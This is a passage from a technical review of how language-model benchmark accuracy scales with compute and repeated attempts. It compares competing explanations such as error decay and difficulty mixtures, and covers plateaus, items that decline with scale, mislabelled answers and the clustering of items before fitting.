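The most important caveat concerns the source of the randomness. A language model makes random attempts at a fixed target, while the regression has a fixed prediction and a random target. Levi argues that exchanging the two leaves the exponent unchanged. But in the formula for the exchanged version, the success rate no longer depends on how noisy the item is, so the tail that produces b₀ disappears. It would return only if the model's answers were more scattered on harder items, in the right proportion. This may well be true of language models, but it would be a new assumption.

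Levi's analysis of training also requires b₀ to be above 2, because otherwise the average variance of the noise is infinite. Researchers have measured much lower exponents for language models, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. Levi expects the results for repeated attempts to hold for smaller b₀ if training still brings the predictions close to the right values, but the simple 1/N law for the training error would no longer follow.

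Finally, a language model learns its own features, whereas those in a linear regression are fixed. A better representation can turn a hard problem into an easy one, which could change b₀. Levi mentions this possibility and limits the prediction to a fixed architecture. If b₀ kept changing as language models grew, the exponent might never level off in practice, and the regression model would be hard to distinguish from Apple's formula.

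### How the joint laws differ

A smaller model takes less compute to run, so it can make more attempts at a question with the same amount of compute. Roberts and colleagues wanted a joint law to work out how this should affect training. They trained or collected 106 models with at most 901 million parameters each and tested them on eight tasks.

They tried two laws. The first adds a term G/k^γ to a formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens, so training and attempts don't interact. It describes the average of −log pass@k over items, as in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, not the logarithm of the average. The second assumes that success rates follow a Beta distribution whose mean and spread depend on the model's loss. Its exponent in k approaches a finite limit as training improves, because the loss has a floor.

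The next table compares what happens to the exponent in k as compute grows.

| Law or model | Exponent in k as compute grows |
|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Rises in proportion to log compute, without limit |
| Levi | Rises, then stays at b₀ |
| Roberts and colleagues, added term | γ for the added term; the slope of the whole curve rises towards γ if E is small |
| Roberts and colleagues, Beta distribution | Approaches a limit set by the lowest possible loss |
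| Item response theory, exponential tail | Stays at λ/d |
| Item response theory, bell curve | Rises roughly in proportion to log compute |

Under the added-term law, the terms for parameters and tokens remain however many attempts a model makes. A weak model's pass rate therefore stops rising even on items it occasionally solves, which is implausible. Still, both of Roberts and colleagues' laws led to the same advice, to train much smaller models on far more tokens than the Chinchilla laws recommend. Because the two formulas are so different, their agreement gives the advice some support, but it doesn't show which law is better.

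### An experiment that could decide

Over the range of existing data, a rising exponent is consistent with both Apple's formula and Levi's, but their predictions differ at higher compute. If the trend for the Pythia models on MATH continued, a model with a thousand times the compute of the largest one would have an exponent of about 0.6, and ten times as many attempts would cut −log pass@k by a factor of four. If the exponent had already leveled off at 0.37, the factor would be 2.3.

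Researchers could test Apple's formula against Levi's by training a series of models with the same method over at least five powers of ten in compute, and giving each model thousands of attempts at the same items. They would then plot each model's exponent in k, measured over the same range of k, against log compute. A straight line would support Apple's formula, and a plateau would support Levi's.

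The benchmark would have to be much larger than 128 problems, because a strong model may leave only two or three of those unsolved, far too few to measure a tail. The researchers should also remove items with wrong answer keys, because a few unsolvable items would flatten the strongest models' curves, which would look like saturation. They should estimate the exponent from the number of successes on each item, not from the slope of the pass@k curve.

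A plateau alone would not prove that item difficulty caused it, since the training method might have reached its own limit. Researchers could check by changing the items while keeping the same models. With artificial problems, such as sums whose length they control, they could make the hard tail of the difficulty distribution heavier or lighter and see whether the plateau moved by the predicted amount.

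## Benchmarks that do not follow the simple curve

An explanation of the log-accuracy law should also predict when a benchmark will depart from it, which often happens. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the models from Gadre and colleagues' study on all 46 of its tasks, not only the 17 used for forecasts. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, it fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to extrapolate.

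A task can fail Lourie and colleagues' test and still follow the log-accuracy law, so the 61% figure is not the law's failure rate. They tested whether performance is a straight-line function of pretraining loss after a simple transformation, such as an exponential. Suppose the reducible loss, L − E, falls as C^(−0.18) while −log Q falls as C^(−0.36). Then −log Q is proportional to (L − E)², and accuracy plotted against loss is an S-shaped curve, which they would probably class as a sudden jump. These exponents are realistic, since the fitted exponent for GSM8K is 0.37 and the exponent for loss can be about half that.

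They also found that small changes in setup could alter a trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved cleanly in another group's results, where the test had more answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the second group's results because those models covered too narrow a range of loss. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better for a task. This problem affects only predictions from loss, because a law that predicts performance from compute does not use validation text.

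Krajewski and colleagues report that their forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies between benchmarks. To estimate this threshold, they moved the cut-off between fitted and held-out runs from 6 × 10¹⁹ to 5 × 10²² FLOPs and counted a forecast as successful if its relative error was below 10%. The compute law needed the least compute, followed closely by the broken power law, and the two-stage methods needed much more. They also warn that their results depend on the training data, and that benchmarks combining different kinds of task may improve in steps or even decline for a while.

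The two explanations differ on why curves fitted to small models can forecast larger models' scores poorly. In an error-decay process with answers of one length, the exponent is the same at every accuracy, so researchers should be able to estimate it from small models once they have measured those models' low scores precisely enough. In a mixture of difficulties, small models solve only the easiest items, so their scores provide little information about the rest. Giving small models many attempts per item would reduce the noise in their scores. If the forecasts were still poor, that would favour the mixture explanation.

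### Plateaus and double steps

Suppose half of a benchmark's items are easy and half are hard, and accuracy on each half follows the log-accuracy law. The easy half improves fastest at compute C₀ and the hard half at 1,000 C₀. The next table compares items that improve steeply (exponent 1) with items that improve gradually (exponent 0.30).

| Compute | Easy half, steep | Hard half, steep | Whole benchmark, steep | Whole benchmark, gradual |
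|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₀ | 37% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| 10 C₀ | 90% | 0% | 45% | 31% |
| 100 C₀ | 99% | 0.005% | 50% | 46% |
| 1,000 C₀ | 99.9% | 37% | 68% | 63% |
| 10⁴ C₀ | 100% | 90% | 95% | 77% |
| 10⁵ C₀ | 100% | 99% | 99.5% | 87% |

With steep items, accuracy rises, stalls near 50% and rises again. The exponent of −log Q drops to 0.05 between 10 C₀ and 100 C₀, then reaches 0.89 between 1,000 C₀ and 10⁴ C₀. With gradual items, the plateau disappears even though the gap in difficulty is just as wide, so a smooth curve doesn't show that difficulties are evenly spread.

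An error-decay process with answers of one length cannot produce a plateau. A mixture of two very different lengths could, but only if the compute gap between them were large compared with the range over which each improves. In the earlier mixture of 5-step and 50-step answers, the gap was a factor of about 2,100, and accuracy rose more slowly in the middle but did not level off. If two clusters of steep items caused the plateau, second attempts there would add almost nothing to accuracy, as with sharp thresholds.

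Some popular benchmarks do contain clusters. *STEM* reports that only 20% of the items in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 35% of those in GSM8K have intermediate difficulty for the Qwen3 family of models. The rest are too easy or too hard for most of these models. These proportions depend on the models as much as on the items. Even the smallest Qwen3 model has an official GSM8K score of 60%, so many items that are easy for the whole family would distinguish between the weaker models in the Apple study.

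*STEM* also points to irregular GPQA scores, which it attributes partly to overfitting. For example, Qwen3-8B scores 44.4%, while the larger Qwen3-14B scores 39.9%. All the reported scores are multiples of 1/198, which suggests a test of 198 questions, so the drop is nine questions. If two equally good models differed on fifty questions, and chance decided which was right on each, their scores would typically be about seven questions apart. Chance could therefore explain much of this irregularity without clusters or overfitting.

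### Items that get worse before they get better

Success on some items falls as models improve, which is a more serious problem for the simple curve. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks, including the 14,042 questions of MMLU. They scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the right option's share of the probability the model gave to all the options, and sorted the questions by the smaller models' average score. As compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, in a U shape, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and then rose steadily. The two trends roughly cancelled at first, so overall performance barely changed until scores on the easy questions began their second rise.

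Some benchmarks depart from the simple curve because models learn a misleading shortcut before the right method. For example, one MMLU question asks in which direction heat does *not* flow. The smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to an answer that would be right without the "not", and 18% to the correct one. A model that ignores the negation gets worse at such questions as its knowledge of physics improves, until it learns to take the "not" into account.

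The sorting may exaggerate the pattern. Suppose very small models divide their probability evenly among four options, so that every question scores −0.56. Slightly larger models might develop preferences unrelated to knowledge, such as favouring the first option. Their scores would rise on questions where that option was correct and fall on the others. Sorting by these scores would put the questions that rose in the easy group and those that fell in the hard group, so the two curves would separate. If still larger models lost the preference, the curves would come together again. Wu and Lo could reduce this problem by using difficulty ratings from people instead of the models' results.

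Even so, a few real cases of declining success are enough to contradict what both explanations assume about individual items. With a sharp threshold, an item stays solved once a model has passed it. Success also never declines with an item response curve of positive discrimination or an error rate that falls as a power law. A mixture could allow for misleading shortcuts by giving an item two thresholds, one for learning the shortcut and a later one for overcoming it, but the distribution of both would then need explaining. The average curve could still look regular if few items decline or if gains on other items offset the losses.

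Wu and Lo used the two trends to forecast the later jump in accuracy. They fitted a second-degree polynomial to the hard questions and a fifth-degree one to the easy questions, averaged the two, and converted the result to accuracy. On three tasks, this method captured the jump better than a standard S-shaped curve. However, it relied on information a real forecaster would not have, because they located the start of each jump by hand from the full results and chose the polynomials to suit shapes they had already seen.

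Many answers can also change from right to wrong, and from wrong to right, without any change in a model's training. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Curves, Unstable Items*, gave fixed models different numbers of frames from the same videos. Across four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, the models got between 12.5% and 25.5% of the items right with less visual information but wrong with more. In one comparison of 786 items, going from 128 to 256 frames turned 23 right answers wrong and 18 wrong answers right, so accuracy hardly changed.

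Not all of these changes are caused by scale. When Sun and colleagues kept the number of frames at 64 and only selected them differently, 18 answers became wrong and 19 became right, nearly as many changes as from doubling the frames. Many items are probably so close to the boundary between right and wrong that a small difference can change the result. Single answers from models trained with different amounts of compute may also differ for this reason. Repeated attempts would show whether an item's success rate had fallen.

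### Wrong labels and persistent errors

If an answer key is wrong for a share w of the items and a good model never gives the listed answer on those items, accuracy can't exceed 1 − w, so the constant E in the Apple formula with a ceiling is −log(1 − w). With w = 5%, E is 0.051. Suppose the other term, A/C^α, starts at 0.25 and halves with each tenfold increase in compute. The total then falls from 0.30 to 0.18, 0.11 and 0.08, and its line on a log-log plot flattens. The apparent exponent shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14, although the true one is 0.30 throughout.

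Success also declines on mislabelled items as models improve. On a four-option question, a model that guesses picks the answer wrongly marked as correct a quarter of the time, while a model that knows the subject never does.

Adding a ceiling to the Apple forecasts reduced the average error on the larger models from 2.0 to 0.8 percentage points for the five benchmarks with a fitted ceiling below 100%. The error for WebQS fell from 1.7 to 0.3 points even though its fitted ceiling of 51% is implausible. The extra constant probably compensated for some other curvature. Only checking the questions by hand can show whether a ceiling comes from bad labels. Even a real ceiling does not help to choose between the explanations, since both allow for faulty questions.

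Some errors on correctly labelled items may not respond to scale either. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, studied 26 models that answer questions about images, from the InternVL and QwenVL families. The language part of each model had between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The group tested the models on four multiple-choice benchmarks with images from 224 pixels to 8K, which made 650 combinations of model, benchmark and image size. They described the error rate as

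error = e + A/N^α + B/R^β

where N is the size of the language part, R is the number of visual tokens (the pieces in which the model receives the image), and e is the error that would remain at unlimited scale. The formula fitted well overall, with an R² of 0.90.

Zhao and colleagues then followed each question through all the sizes in a model series, which gave 19,890 trajectories. Average accuracy was above 90% on 20.0% of them, between 20% and 90% on 49.4%, and below 20% on 30.7%. In the lowest group, the probability of the right option rose by an average of only 0.014 from the quarter of settings that used the least compute to the quarter that used the most, compared with 0.239 in the middle group. That small average includes rises of more than 0.05 on 32% of the lowest group's trajectories and falls of more than 0.05 on 28%.

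These questions are described as out of reach at every scale tested, but an average accuracy below the 20% cut-off does not establish that. A series with four model sizes and six image sizes has 24 settings. If only the largest model solved a question, and only at four of the six image sizes, the question's average accuracy would be 17% and it would count as unresponsive. The cut-off therefore puts questions that have just become solvable in the same group as questions that no model will ever solve.

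The group fitted 40 curves to perception and reasoning tasks, and most had a floor, e, close to zero, with a median of 0.001 for both kinds of task. A minority had high floors, which raised the averages to 0.07 for perception and 0.16 for reasoning. A benchmark's average curve can evidently seem to approach perfect accuracy even when many of its questions have hardly improved so far. A mixture with a long tail of hard questions can produce this pattern, but a process in which all questions improve together could not. The study varied model size and image detail instead of training compute, so it does not test the log-accuracy law directly.

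### Grouping items before fitting

If a benchmark's curve is irregular because its items differ, fitting similar items separately should improve forecasts. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, a study from ByteDance, tested this on eight benchmarks, using eight small models to predict the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model.

1. Each small model made 100 attempts at every item, and the item's success rates were listed in order of model size.
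2. A clustering algorithm grouped items with similar lists.
3. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each group, Q = g + (1 − g) exp(−a/C^b − c), where g allows for guessing and c for a ceiling.
4. They set aside groups that showed no usable trend, and forecast the large model's accuracy on the rest.
5. They converted this forecast to the full benchmark with a smooth curve fitted to the scores of existing models.

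This method combines the two explanations. Within a group, the researchers derive the curve from an error-decay assumption, that the loss on the right answer falls as a power law. Between groups, difficulty varies. They cluster the items because averaging success rates is not the same as averaging losses. If the losses have mean μ and a small variance σ², then

−log Q ≈ μ − σ²/2

For example, if half the items have a loss of 0.5 and half have a loss of 1.5, the formula gives 0.875 and the exact value is 0.880. (The correction printed in the paper is different and would give 0.71.) As training changes the spread of losses, the formula's last term changes too, so a power law in μ no longer gives a power law in −log Q. This term stays small when the items in each group have similar losses.

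The grouped forecasts had a mean error of 1.55 percentage points and a maximum error of 2.68. Fitting one exponential curve to each whole benchmark gave a mean error of 3.10, and the broken power law gave 5.17. The single exponential curve was more accurate than grouping on TriviaQA and on MBPP, a set of programming tasks. For a model with a different architecture, grouping had a smaller advantage, with a mean error of 3.11 points against 3.95 for the single curve, and its maximum error was slightly higher.

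Part of the improvement came from published results for other large models, such as Qwen2-72B, which the conversion in the last step can use but the simpler methods did not have. Without this conversion step, the mean error was 2.24 points, still better than with one curve per benchmark. The clustering algorithm also mattered. K-means, an ordinary one, gave a mean error of 3.06 points, almost no improvement. Because the researchers compared the algorithms on the same 70-billion-parameter model, the 1.55-point error is probably somewhat optimistic.

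They also tested the formula without its allowances for guessing and ceilings, which leaves exp(−a/C^b). On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, removing only the ceiling raised the error from 0.5 to 4.1 points, and removing both allowances raised it to 8.9. The simple curve therefore needed both allowances even within groups of similar items.

*STEM* goes further and keeps only items where the answers switch once from wrong to right as model size increases. It treats reversals as signs of overfitting, but they can also happen by chance. If eight models had success rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on an item and each tried it once, their results would show no reversal only 28% of the time. Keeping only items without reversals therefore makes the switch from wrong to right look sharper than it is. The method is designed to rank new models cheaply, so it provides no evidence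 on whether grouping items improves forecasts based on compute.

### Which benchmarks and runs remain

How well the simple formula fits may also depend on which results researchers leave out. The fit in the Apple study, by Krajewski and colleagues, omits runs within five points of chance, where accuracy is most likely to plateau, decline or show no trend. The study's check on a second training dataset used only the eight benchmarks on which the models clearly beat chance. Its twelve fitted benchmarks do not include MMLU, on which Wu and Lo found a long flat stretch followed by a jump, although the study used MMLU scores elsewhere. Gadre and colleagues' forecasts likewise covered 17 tasks on which small models already did well.

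Such choices are reasonable for forecasting, since scores at chance contain little information. They also narrow the claim, because it is easier to find a formula that fits benchmark scores after models have begun to improve than one that also predicts when improvement begins. However, filtering out the small runs cannot by itself explain why the formula forecasts the scores of larger models that were not used to fit it.

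Poor tuning can also hide a regular law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters using many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They could see no scaling law for loss with 4 combinations per model size, but a law appeared with 64 and was accurate with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to the settings than large ones. The experiments measured loss, not benchmark accuracy, but they suggest that some irregular points come from badly tuned small models rather than from item difficulty.

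A fairer test of the log-accuracy law would be to choose the benchmarks and the rules for excluding runs before seeing any results, then count how often the law correctly predicts the accuracy of larger models. Krajewski and colleagues released all their evaluation results, so others can already check how much the paper's fits change if the runs with near-chance accuracy are included.
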